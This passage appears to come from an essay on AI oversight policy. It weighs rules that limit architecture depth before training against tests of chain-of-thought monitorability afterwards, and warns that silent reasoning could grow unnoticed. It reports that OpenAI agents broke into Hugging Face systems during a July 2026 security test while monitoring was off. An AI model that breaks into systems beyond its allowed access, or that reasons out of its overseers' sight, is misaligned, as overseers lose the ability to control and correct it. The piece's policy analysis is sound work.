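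Supporters reply that it is easier to get a feature removed from the next model once there is clear evidence of harm than to forbid it beforehand. That works if the harm appears quickly. But a new architecture might make silent reasoning improve slightly faster with each generation, and the evidence would then become clear only after the company had come to depend on that architecture.

A company could adopt both rules, limiting depth before training and testing monitorability afterwards. The limit would reduce disputes over finished models, and the test would catch losses of monitorability not caused by architecture. Using both rules looks stronger than using either alone, but rivals would still need a way to verify that everyone was following them.

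These rules help only if someone reads the text. In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity, but it was not running at the time.
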